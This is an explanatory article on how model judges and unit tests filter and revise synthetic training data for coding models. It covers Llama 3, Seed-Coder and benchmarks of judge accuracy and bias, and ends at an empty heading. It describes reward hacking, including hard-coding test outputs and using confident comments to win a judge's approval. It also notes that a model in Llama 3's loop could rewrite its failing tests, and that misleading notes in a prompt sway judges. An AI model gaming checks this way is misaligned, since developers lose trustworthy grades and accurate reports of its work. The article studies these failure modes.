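# Using model judges to filter and revise synthetic training data for coding

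## Why are coding models trained on answers that other models wrote and graded?

A coding model is a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, trained to write, explain and repair software. Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code. In post-training, it learns to answer requests from example answers. Most of these examples now come from other models, and often a further model, the judge, selects which ones are good enough to train on.

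### Supervised fine-tuning

The basic post-training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers pair each prompt with a chosen answer and train the model to reproduce that answer. Take a request that *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) uses as its example, to write a function that sorts a list of strings by length. In Python a good answer takes two lines:

```
def sort_by_length(words):
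    return sorted(words, key=len)
```

During training the model receives the prompt and assigns a probability to the first token of this answer, then to the second token given the first, and so on to the end. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each of those tokens becomes more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

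where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns. Pretraining uses the same objective. The difference, according to the textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and does not learn to predict what users will ask.

The formula does not measure whether the answer is correct, so what the model learns depends on which answers are in the training data. If the training pair had contained `sorted(words)`, which sorts alphabetically, the model would have learned that just as readily.

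### Where the answers come from

Developers of early coding models used examples written by people, pairing comments with code from GitHub repositories or questions with answers from StackExchange. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that nobody wrote this material as training data, and a function may have no comment to serve as its prompt. Models could write the missing text. For Code Alpaca, an early dataset, a stronger model expanded a small set of human-written prompts into a large collection of requests and answers. A later method, OSS-Instruct, starts from real open-source code and has a model write a request to go with it.

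Answers written by a model are synthetic data, which Lambert defines in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training as any training data that an AI model generated in some part. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), he writes that "synthetic generation has largely won" for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because strong models write better answers than most people can supply at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Synthetic datasets have grown from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca, a general-purpose set from 2023, to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025.

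Direct evidence suggests that replacing human-written solutions with model-written ones does little harm to a coding model's performance. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions and another on model-written solutions to the same problems. The two versions scored within one point of each other on pass@1, the share of test problems that a model solves in a single attempt.

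Distillation means training a weaker model, called the student, on the output of a stronger model, called the teacher. In an older and narrower sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which requires more than the teacher's text. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher to generate command-line tasks and worked attempts at them. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using different teachers for different subjects, with GLM-5.2 writing the competitive-programming answers and Kimi K3 writing the answers in mathematics and science.

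A teacher's text is rarely what the student would have written. Data is on-policy if the model being trained would be likely to write it, and off-policy otherwise. If the student usually answers the sorting request by calling `sorted`, the two-line function above is on-policy, while a teacher's hand-written merge sort is off-policy, though just as correct. The standard worry about off-policy data, which Lambert describes, is that the student is trained to continue text the teacher began, but in use has to continue its own. One slightly odd token can put it in a position that training never covered, where further errors become more likely.

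Rejection sampling produces answers that are better than a model's average but still in its own style. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, often from the model they want to improve, and keep only those that a grader accepts. The grader may be a test, a judge, or a reward model, which is a network that rates the quality of an answer with a single number. Developers then run SFT on the kept answers. Many also sample from a teacher this way.

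The rule for selecting answers can determine which prompts stay in the training set. In Lambert's toy example, each of five prompts has four scored answers. If the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, all five prompts stay. If the developer instead keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall, the third prompt supplies two (scored 0.9 and 0.7), and the fifth, on which the model did worst, supplies none because its best answer scores only 0.6.

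### Running the code or reading it

One of the two ways to grade code is an execution check, which runs the code, usually against unit tests. These call a function with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A unit test for the sorting function might pass in "pear" and "fig" and check that it returns "fig" and "pear". Pipelines normally keep an answer only if it passes every test. Gureja and colleagues use a more general rule that keeps an answer if the fraction of tests it passes reaches a threshold $\tau$, which is usually 1.

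A judge is a language model that receives a task, an answer and an instruction to assess the answer, and returns a verdict, usually without running the code. The practical reason for using a judge, according to Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *CodeJudgeBench*, a test set for such judges, is that running large numbers of solutions takes computing power and a managed environment for each one.

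When code can be run and has good tests, running it gives better evidence than a model judge does, and developers act accordingly. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3.5, where the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the behavior that earns a reward, NVIDIA scored code by running tests and used a judge for mathematics and science. But in several situations, tests are unavailable or inadequate.

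Some coding answers can't be tested by running them. Users ask for pseudo-code, for a change to a few lines of a large program, or for an explanation that includes a code fragment, which is why Meta's developers used a model judge on part of their data for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Other code can run, but only after someone rebuilds the project around it with the right libraries and settings. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) attributes the rise of code judges to the expense of doing this. Tests also don't measure whether a person could read and maintain the code.

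In a synthetic pipeline, a model usually writes the tests too, and they can be poor. Gureja and colleagues gave human programmers 300 Python samples from their own pipeline, with tests that a model had written from the problem description alone. The reviewers rated 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the answers that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests that junior programmers wrote. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were the simplest tests in the study, and more elaborate prompting produced better training data, so the poor results reflect a careless pipeline more than an unavoidable problem.

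Both kinds of grader make two sorts of error. A false pass is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. For example, `sorted(words)`, which sorts alphabetically instead of by length, passes a test whose only input is "a", "bb", "ccc", because that list is already in both orders. A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader refuses. A test might require words of equal length to be in alphabetical order, which wasn't part of the request, and so fail the correct function above. Real benchmarks contain such faults. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) checked the tests of a 460-problem benchmark by submitting functions with empty bodies, and one of them passed. For model judges, Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers could change a judge's accuracy substantially.

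Reward hacking occurs when a model's output exploits such faults to earn a high score without doing the task that the grader was meant to measure. For example, a "sorting" function can recognise the test's input list and return the stored answer. A confident comment about how thoroughly the code handles edge cases might also earn a high score from a judge that reads the code without running it.

### What a judge returns, and what happens next

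Research on judges for software is young and growing fast. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies, 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025, and generated code was by far the most common thing to judge. In the paper's definition, a judge takes criteria, one or more candidate answers and, optionally, a reference solution, and returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

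The judge's result takes one of a few forms, and the form limits how a pipeline can use it. A yes/no verdict on whether the function meets its description can be used directly as a filter. A score from, say, one to five against a rubric (a written list of criteria such as correctness and style) needs a cut-off, and the developer who sets it decides how strict the pipeline is. A choice between two answers needs no cut-off, but it is only relative. If one function wrongly sorts alphabetically and the other crashes, the judge can prefer the first even though neither is fit to train on.

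After the judge grades an answer, the pipeline can keep it, reject it, or send it back for revision. NVIDIA's report describes a pipeline that does all three, though with translated text rather than code. Gemma-4-31B-it translated English documents into Indian languages and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The pipeline kept translations that scored 75 or more. The model used the identified errors to rewrite the others and checked them again, and the pipeline discarded those that still fell short. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model which grades its own translations may favour them.

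When answers can be sent back for revision, it matters for training whether a response is natural or revised. A natural response stays as the model first wrote it, even if a grader picked it from a batch of eight. A revised response is changed after feedback from a judge, a test or another model, then added to the training set as if it were a direct reply. For example, a model writes `sorted(words)`, the judge objects that this sorts alphabetically, and the model adds `key=len`. The resulting training pair contains only the original request and the corrected function, so the student learns to produce in one step an answer that originally took three.

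Developers often repeat the cycle, using the newly trained model to write or grade the next batch. Over several rounds, the data, the model or the judge's standard can shift gradually, which is called drift. If a judge scores commented code slightly higher each time, the model may end up commenting every line.

### The trouble with hard prompts

A hard prompt is a programming task that the answering model usually gets wrong. One of the last problems in a programming olympiad may qualify, but sorting strings by length is too easy for any current model. Models have the most to learn from hard prompts, because they gain little from practising what they can already do. Grading also does the most damage on these prompts, as the following calculation shows.

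Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly nine times in ten and a hard prompt once in ten. With four draws per prompt and a perfect grader, practically every easy prompt yields at least one correct answer, but only about a third of the hard ones do ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$). The other two thirds are dropped from the training set even though the grader made no mistakes. If the grader instead accepts one wrong answer in ten and rejects one correct answer in ten, about 1% of the accepted answers to easy prompts are wrong, compared with half of the accepted answers to hard prompts. This gives developers a reason to use a stricter grader, but a stricter grader usually rejects more correct answers too, leaving even fewer hard prompts in the training set.

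Pipelines can filter out hard problems without anyone intending it. In *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026), a teacher model generates many answers to each question, a judge accepts those whose final result matches the known one, and the pipeline drops questions with too few accepted answers. It is most likely to drop the questions that the teacher seldom gets right. Gureja and colleagues observed this effect directly in code. As they raised the number of tests that an answer had to pass, problems that another model rated as hard disappeared from the training set faster than those it rated as easy.

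Strict judging removed challenging prompts from Llama 3's training data and lowered its benchmark scores. One response to this problem is to loosen the grader and tolerate more wrong answers. Llama 3's developers instead revised the answers to those prompts until the judge accepted them. This keeps the hard prompts in the data, but their answers are the ones the model was least able to write unaided, and their correctness depends on the judge.

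## How does a pipeline that filters and revises work, step by step?

Meta used two methods to filter and revise code for Llama 3, the family of models it released in July 2024. A judge read the answers in one method, while the pipeline ran them in the other.

### The judge in Llama 3's pipeline

For each prompt, the developers typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers from a recent version of the model and sent only the one that a reward model scored highest to the judge. For coding prompts, they sampled from a "code expert", a branch of Llama 3 trained further on a trillion tokens of mostly code.

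Some of these winning answers still contained bugs, and many couldn't be tested by running them. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and kept only answers with a total of 2. This filter would drop a correct function with unreadable variable names, or a tidy function that sorts strings alphabetically when the user asked for order of length, because each scores only 1.

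Meta's general quality filter also combined two signals, but it was more lenient. It kept an example if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or if a Llama judge gave it full marks. Their ratings often differed, and keeping examples that passed either test recovered more of the good ones.

Benchmark scores fell after the developers introduced the strict code filter. They concluded that the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with challenging prompts, so they revised the answers to some of the coding examples in the most challenging category until the judge gave each a score of 2. Meta reports that the resulting balance of quality and difficulty gave the best performance.

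Meta published no numbers for this step, so we don't know how far the scores fell, how many answers the judge removed, how many the developers revised, or how many attempts the revisions took. Meta also didn't say whether a model or a person wrote the revisions. The episode is reasonable evidence that a strict judge can remove hard prompts from the training data. It is much weaker evidence that revision helps, because Meta might have gained as much by accepting a score of 1 on the hardest prompts.

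### Llama 3's execution loop

For code that could run, Meta built a different loop, which produced about one million of the 2.7 million synthetic coding examples used in SFT. Meta built it because training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own answers didn't help and could make it worse. The two smaller models had improved when trained on answers from a larger model, but the largest had no larger model to learn from. Meta therefore used the results of running the code as a source of correction outside the model.

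The loop starts with a snippet of real code, from which a model writes a programming problem, as in OSS-Instruct. Llama 3 then writes a solution, using a prompt that includes general rules of good programming and an instruction to explain its reasoning in comments. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code) check the solution for faults such as syntax errors and uninitialised variables. Next, the model writes unit tests, and the pipeline runs them with the solution in an isolated container.

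If any check fails, the model tries again. It receives the original problem, its faulty solution and the output of the tool that found the fault. Only dialogues that pass every check enter the training set. Meta found that about 20% of solutions were wrong at first but then corrected this way.

That figure should be read with care, because after a failed unit test the model could change either the code or the test. Suppose it is asked to sort words by length, writes `sorted(words)`, and fails a test that expects "fig" before "apple". It can add `key=len`, or it can rewrite the test to expect alphabetical order. Either change produces a pass, and Meta doesn't report how many of the corrections were of each kind. The model also wrote the tests, so some of the ones it changed will have been wrong to begin with, and forbidding such changes would have prevented it from fixing them.

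Meta used two further methods for its synthetic code. To get more examples in less common programming languages, it had Llama 3 translate code from common ones, then checked the translations by parsing, compiling and running them. Running code reveals little about the quality of explanations and documentation, so for these Meta used backtranslation. Llama 3 explained a piece of real code, wrote new code from the explanation alone, and then judged how faithful the new code was to the original. This is easier than grading correctness and style, because the judge has real code to compare against. Meta trained on the highest-scoring examples. Backtranslation supplied about 1.2 million dialogues.

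### Seed-Coder's answer to the same problem

ByteDance's developers lost hard examples in the same way a year later. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter coding model that they fine-tuned on about 3 million pairs of requests and answers, most of them synthetic. A parser first removed answers with syntax errors. A model then scored the remaining answers for correctness alone, and the pipeline discarded those with low scores. A model also rated each example's difficulty, and the pipeline discarded those rated below 3 out of 10.

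The difficulty filter removed easy examples to make the dataset harder, but the correctness filter counteracted this by removing many of the hardest examples, because those with high difficulty scores also had higher error rates.

To recover hard examples, the developers had the model write each solution and its unit tests, then ran both in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The model revised each failing solution until it passed all its tests or reached a maximum number of attempts. The developers also sampled the harder examples more often during training.

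Seed-Coder's revised answers had to pass tests, whereas Llama 3's had to satisfy a judge. For Seed-Coder, the same model wrote each solution and its tests, so both could reflect the same misreading of the request. The tests could also have the kinds of fault that Gureja and colleagues found in model-written tests. ByteDance doesn't report how many hard examples the loop recovered, or how Seed-Coder would have performed without it.

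### The procedure as a program

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
def build_training_set(prompts, threshold, max_revisions):
    training_set = []
    for prompt in prompts:
        answer = write(prompt)
        revisions = 0
        while True:
            score, feedback = judge(prompt, answer)
            if score >= threshold:
                training_set.append((prompt, answer))
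                break
            if not is_hard(prompt) or revisions == max_revisions:
                break    # the prompt drops out of the training set
            answer = revise(prompt, answer, feedback)
            revisions += 1
    return training_set
```

With Llama 3's judge, `threshold` is 2, so an answer that gets 1 for style and 0 for correctness fails. If its prompt counts as hard, the program passes the request, the answer and the judge's feedback to `revise`, and stores only a version that scores 2.

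Setting `max_revisions` to 0 turns the program into a plain filter. Replacing `judge` with a function that runs unit tests turns it into Seed-Coder's repair loop. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) presents an algorithm of this type for generating training data in programming languages with few existing examples. The model uses compiler errors and failed tests to correct its code until every test passes or the number of rounds exceeds a fixed maximum.

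### What the filter does to 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 800 easy prompts, of which the model answers 80% correctly, and 200 hard ones, of which it answers 30% correctly. The model writes one answer to each. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the difficulty of the prompt. Before any revision, the filter produces these results:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
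|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 800 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 160 | 140 |
| Correct answers accepted | 576 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false passes) | 32 | 28 |
| All answers kept | 608 | 82 |
| Share of kept answers that are wrong | 5% | 34% |

Hard prompts made up 20% of the original set but account for only about 12% of the answers kept (82 of 690). In this example, the judge accepts a smaller share of answers to hard prompts because more of those answers are wrong, not because it is biased against hard prompts. For the same reason, about a third of the hard answers it keeps are wrong, compared with about 5% of the easy ones.

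If a stricter judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, only 7 of the 49 surviving hard answers (about 14%) are wrong. However, hard prompts then make up less than 10% of the training set. Controlled experiments are needed to tell whether the lower error rate makes up for the lost prompts.

The example also suggests why a developer would revise only the hard answers. The original judge rejects 192 easy answers, of which 64 were correct, so a third of the work of revising them would go into code that had nothing wrong with it. Of the 118 hard answers it rejects, only 6 were correct. The developer needs just 70 of these 118 to pass after revision. The training set would then have 152 hard answers and 608 easy ones, which brings the hard share back to 20%. How many of those 70 would be correct depends on the reviser as well as the judge. The 28 wrong answers that the judge accepted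 the first time never reach the reviser.

Drawing more answers is another way to recover hard prompts. In this example, the judge accepts 41% of single answers to hard prompts (27% correct and 14% wrong). If the developer draws up to four answers to each prompt and stops at the first one accepted, about 176 of the 200 hard prompts stay in the set, and their share of it recovers to about 18%. A third of the accepted answers to hard prompts are still wrong, because the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates on every draw. These figures assume that the model has the same 30% chance of solving each hard prompt. On a prompt that it never solves, further draws can only add wrong answers.

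Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, combined extra sampling with revision. To train the smaller of their two models, they had a teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generate 1.2 million worked solutions to 22,000 competition problems, an average of about 55 per problem, with more for the difficult ones. They also included examples in which the teacher improves an earlier solution, partly because they wanted the trained models to refine their code after each round of submissions in competitions.

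### Choosing the judge and the threshold

A high threshold doesn't guarantee a strict filter. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English models, describes a pipeline whose judge scores answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The pipeline keeps only answers that score 5 on all five, a higher threshold than Meta's. Yet most of the 113,796 coding prompts still had an answer after this and two other filters: 80% when the answering model used low reasoning effort (reasoning only briefly before it answered), 84% at medium effort and 68% at high effort. A judge that gives full marks freely will let most answers through any threshold, and in this pipeline the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the answers. The pipeline didn't revise the answers it rejected.

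Recording why the judge rejects examples helps a developer see what it is actually selecting for. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) does this for agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands and editing files. It aimed to train an agent to delegate parts of a task while giving each helper access only to the tools and files it needs. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, followed a step-by-step procedure to produce 4,413 trajectories (records of complete attempts). The judge didn't see the procedure, and the pipeline removed it from the training examples, because the trained agent would have to manage without one.

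The judge accepted 2,871 trajectories, or 65%, and rejected 1,542. It found an incorrect or incomplete result in 895 of the rejected trajectories. It also found that in 431 the agent hadn't genuinely used the skill the task was meant to exercise, 385 were unnatural as a record of someone solving a problem, and 129 broke the rules on protected files. These counts add up to more than 1,542 because some trajectories failed on several grounds. At least 647 of the rejected trajectories had no fault recorded in their result, so a filter that checked only the final result would have kept them.

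GLM-5.2 was both the teacher and the judge. As a check, GPT-6 Sol judged 100 of the same trajectories and reached the same overall verdict on 91, so the choice between these two judges made little difference to the filter. The agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, since two models can make the same mistake.

Developers can also limit how much depends on the judge. *CRAFT* (2026) first runs the code and rejects whatever fails, then rejects results that are empty or lack a requested figure. A group of judges then checks the rest for mismatches between the request, the plan and the code. These steps reduced more than 100,000 attempts to 15,100.

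*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives its judge a still smaller role. The pipeline keeps coding-agent trajectories with a reward above 0.5 and checks them against fixed rules, such as a ban on seeking information outside the task. It discards clear violations and sends only ambiguous cases to the judge, so the judge's mistakes can affect only trajectories that the rules flagged. An ambiguous case enters the training set only if the judge decides that the apparent violation was harmless. Cases the judge can't resolve stay out.

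A grader can also both read code and run it. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that plays the user, tries out the code or commands in each answer, and decides from the output and errors whether the answer helped. A separate judge then compares answers to the same request in pairs and ranks them on accuracy, usefulness and style. If every pair is compared, the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for 4 answers to 28 for 8.

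### What the reviser sees and may change

If a reviser is told only that its answer failed, it has no information about the fault. The algorithm in *Selective Left-Shift* therefore supplies the compiler's errors and the expected and actual outputs for each failed test. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which covers industrial work such as chip design and code for graphics processors, adds logs, inputs that break the program, differences between electrical signals in a simulation, and measurements of what slows the code down. Detailed feedback makes it easier to repair the code, but also to write code that satisfies one particular test and nothing else.

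Llama 3's execution loop let the model change the tests it had failed. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a stricter pipeline, in which a model translates programming problems into formal specifications, exact statements of what a program must do, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The same freedom would be especially harmful here, because the model could pass by making its specification vaguer. The pipeline therefore lets each repair change only the block of code at fault, not the parts that have already passed. The model gets up to 18 rounds, using compiler errors, failed tests and a judge's comments.

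Pipelines differ in how many attempts they allow. *WebWorld* (2026) allows up to 10 rounds to repair a web page. In each round, a model that can read images criticises the page, and the pipeline turns an acceptable criticism into a condition that the repair must meet. It then runs the repaired page in a browser to check the condition. Of the roughly 60,000 repairs that reached the browser check, 24,350, or about 41%, were rejected. The reason for each rejection, such as partial progress, went into the next round's criticism. When a judge makes the final decision without such a check, a higher limit recovers more prompts but also gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer.

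Sometimes fixing the task matters more than fixing the answer. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) applies a judge to software-engineering tasks, each made up of a bug description and tests for the fix. Of 17,861 tasks that had already passed an automatic check, the judge rejected 30.0% because their tests were too loose and 17.6% because they were too restrictive. It rewrote the bug description in a further 16.4%. Besides reading the tests, the judge wrote trial fixes, ran them through the scorer used in training, and used the resulting scores in its verdicts. Revising answers to the rejected tasks would have steered those answers toward faulty tests.

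The last choice is what to store. The program above keeps only the final answer, but the pipeline for *InCoder-32B* also stores the failed attempt and the feedback with the repaired solution, as a separate type of example among its 2.5 million. A developer can also use failed attempts without repairing them. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a model mark the wrong steps in an agent's unsuccessful attempts. They kept those steps in the input to the model being trained but excluded them from the training loss, so that it could learn from the sound steps around an error without learning to reproduce the error.

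## How well can a model judge tell correct code from incorrect code?

The 1,000-prompt example assumed a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Measured rates vary widely. In the newest test, six current models accepted about 1% of buggy programs, but the programs were short and the tasks familiar. Small judges grading answers to contest problems accept roughly 25% to 60% of the wrong answers.

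### Judging one function at a time

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. Six were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. Each judge saw a task description and one function, without a reference solution, and the researchers compared its verdict with test results. They first removed 86 of the 460 benchmark problems as unreliable, mostly because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests.

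GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight, but still a poor judge. It accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones in Java, and 46% and 35% in Python. Its agreement with the tests was 0.21 in Java and 0.10 in Python, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other prompts, including one for step-by-step reasoning, made little difference to the results.

The researchers read a sample of mistakes from all eight judges. In 37% of the false passes, the judge had overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for null values that the description asked for. In another 32%, it lacked information about which parts of the surrounding project the function had to use. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was that the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported something as missing when it was there.

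A follow-up experiment tested whether correct verdicts came from understanding the code. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a bug and one that looked different but behaved identically, for example with a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent versions in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. The models may therefore have rejected some of the buggy versions simply because the code had been altered.

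### Choosing between two answers

CodeJudgeBench, the test set by Jiang and colleagues, gives judges the easier task of picking the correct answer from a pair. It has 2,103 pairs of solutions to programming problems, 2,409 pairs of repairs to faulty code and 840 pairs of unit tests, for a total of 5,352. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and strong models of early 2025 wrote the answers. For solutions and repairs, the correct answer passes every test and the incorrect one fails at least one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

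| Judge | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning model | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning model | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Open reasoning model | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small open reasoning model | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-14B | Trained as a judge | 57.0% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Trained as a judge | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General model | 54.8% |
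| AceCodeRM-7B | Reward model for code | 52.9% |

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so they can trace the code on an example, notice a contradiction and go back. Jiang and colleagues credit this self-checking for their lead. Self-checking matters more on this benchmark than on earlier ones because strong models wrote the incorrect answers, and the bugs are often subtle. A judge that goes by general appearance has little basis for choosing between two plausible programs.

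RM-R1-32B was trained specifically to judge, but it scored 62.6%, lower than the 67.7% scored by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the reasoning model it was built on. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the data used to train judges mostly records general human preferences and contains too little code.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 98.9% of the benchmark's easy code-generation pairs and 62.2% of the hard ones. A pair counts as hard when strong judges often get it wrong, so lower scores on hard pairs follow partly from the definition. A developer needs to know how well the judge does on problems that are hard to solve, which may be a different set, so the benchmark is less informative about hard prompts than its labels suggest.

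Choosing between two answers is also easier than filtering them one by one. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, roughly half the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B gave the correct answer the higher score in 39% of pairs, the lower score in 11%, and the same score in 49%. A filter with a cut-off would have to keep both answers or reject both in every tied pair.

### Current judges

The judges in those two studies are now one to three years old. In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested six smaller current models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models reviewed 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 612 of which had a bug. When prompted only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. The rejection rate for programs labelled correct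 ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

Many of those rejections turned out to be right. Further checks with counterexamples found defects in 79 programs that had passed the study's first audit of the labels. Some were Java translations that gave wrong results when an integer grew too large. With corrected labels, the average false-rejection rate fell to 3.7%. This figure is probably a little too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected, so defective programs that every judge accepted were more likely to keep their "correct" label.

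Judges have improved on this material. In Jin and Chen's original study, five older models rejected 41.9% of the programs labelled correct. In the replication, the six newer models rejected 14.9% of the same programs under the same scoring.

In a pipeline that revises answers, the judge usually has to explain what is wrong, and this makes it somewhat stricter. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections from 3.7% to 5.9% on the corrected labels but barely changed the share of buggy programs accepted.

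The results come from short functions in well-known benchmarks, so they may not hold for harder or less familiar code. The study also describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

Judges can't find some errors by reading the code alone. *Delulu* (2026) tests them on pairs of completions for a gap in existing code, where one completion is real and the other uses something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up package. The best of four frontier judges, GPT-5.2-Codex, accepted the real completion and rejected the false one in 56% to 90% of pairs. Invented imports were the hardest to catch, because nothing in the code shows whether a package exists. The researchers hadn't yet run the code to confirm the labels,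 so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been correct verdicts.

Small judges often accept wrong solutions to contest problems. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 26% of a small model's wrong LiveCodeBench programs, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% and Gemma-3-12B accepted 60%. Requiring all three to accept a program reduced false passes to 16%. If the judges erred independently, only about 7% of wrong programs would have passed all three ($0.26 \times 0.45 \times 0.60$). Adding judges helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because they tend to accept the same wrong programs.

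### What sways a judge besides correctness

In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently favoured the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

What a judge hears about an answer can matter even more. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, took the pairs from CodeJudgeBench and added notes to the prompt that described the two answers. The code stayed the same. They tested eleven such notes, along with swapped order, and always wrote the note to favour the first answer. This table gives the accuracy of two small judges on the code-generation pairs:

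| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Qwen3-4B, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Revised for clarity and correctness | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

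Accuracy rises in one position and falls in the other, so the note mostly changes which answer the judge prefers. If it helped the judge find the correct answer, accuracy would rise in both positions. In the last row, describing an answer as long made both judges less likely to choose it, which is surprising given the common worry that judges favour long answers.

A GPT model was more accurate to begin with, but the notes still changed its accuracy. When the first of two code-generation answers was correct, calling it a revised version raised accuracy from 80.0% to 89.2%, and calling it long and detailed lowered accuracy to 70.0%. On unit tests, a note about rich formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. Zhao and colleagues reported this model's results only with the correct answer first, so the gains don't show that it judged better.

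In pipelines that send answers back to be fixed, the judge may accept an answer more readily if the prompt says it has been revised, whether or not the bug is gone. The experiment compared pairs, so the effect on a single yes/no verdict is unknown, but leaving the answer's history out of the prompt has no downside.

Variable names also affect the verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) replaced the variable names in Python programs with random strings of different lengths. Compared with the original, meaningful names, one-character names made judges harsher, while names of two or more characters made them more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. The effect applied to both correct and incorrect programs, so longer names would lead judges to reject fewer correct programs but also pass more incorrect ones.

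Judges can also overrate code that contains subtle errors or unrequested additions. *DevBench* (2026) compared scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash with human scores on 450 code completions. The scores differed by more than two points on 50 completions, and the judge gave the higher score on 31 of those. In 19 of the 31, the code looked plausible but had a subtle logical error, such as a loop that stopped one step early. The other 12 contained unrequested code, such as extra helper functions, which the judge rewarded and the human reviewers marked down.

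Stripping comments before judging keeps them from misleading the judge, but it also removes information the judge uses. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did about one percentage point worse, on average, without comments. Judges did best when they saw the whole reply, including any explanation around the code.

Finally, the wording of the prompt can greatly change which programs a model accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Llama-3.1-8B with a strict prompt accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. Neither prompt made the model a useful filter, because it could hardly tell correct programs from wrong ones.

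### A judge that approved code that could not run

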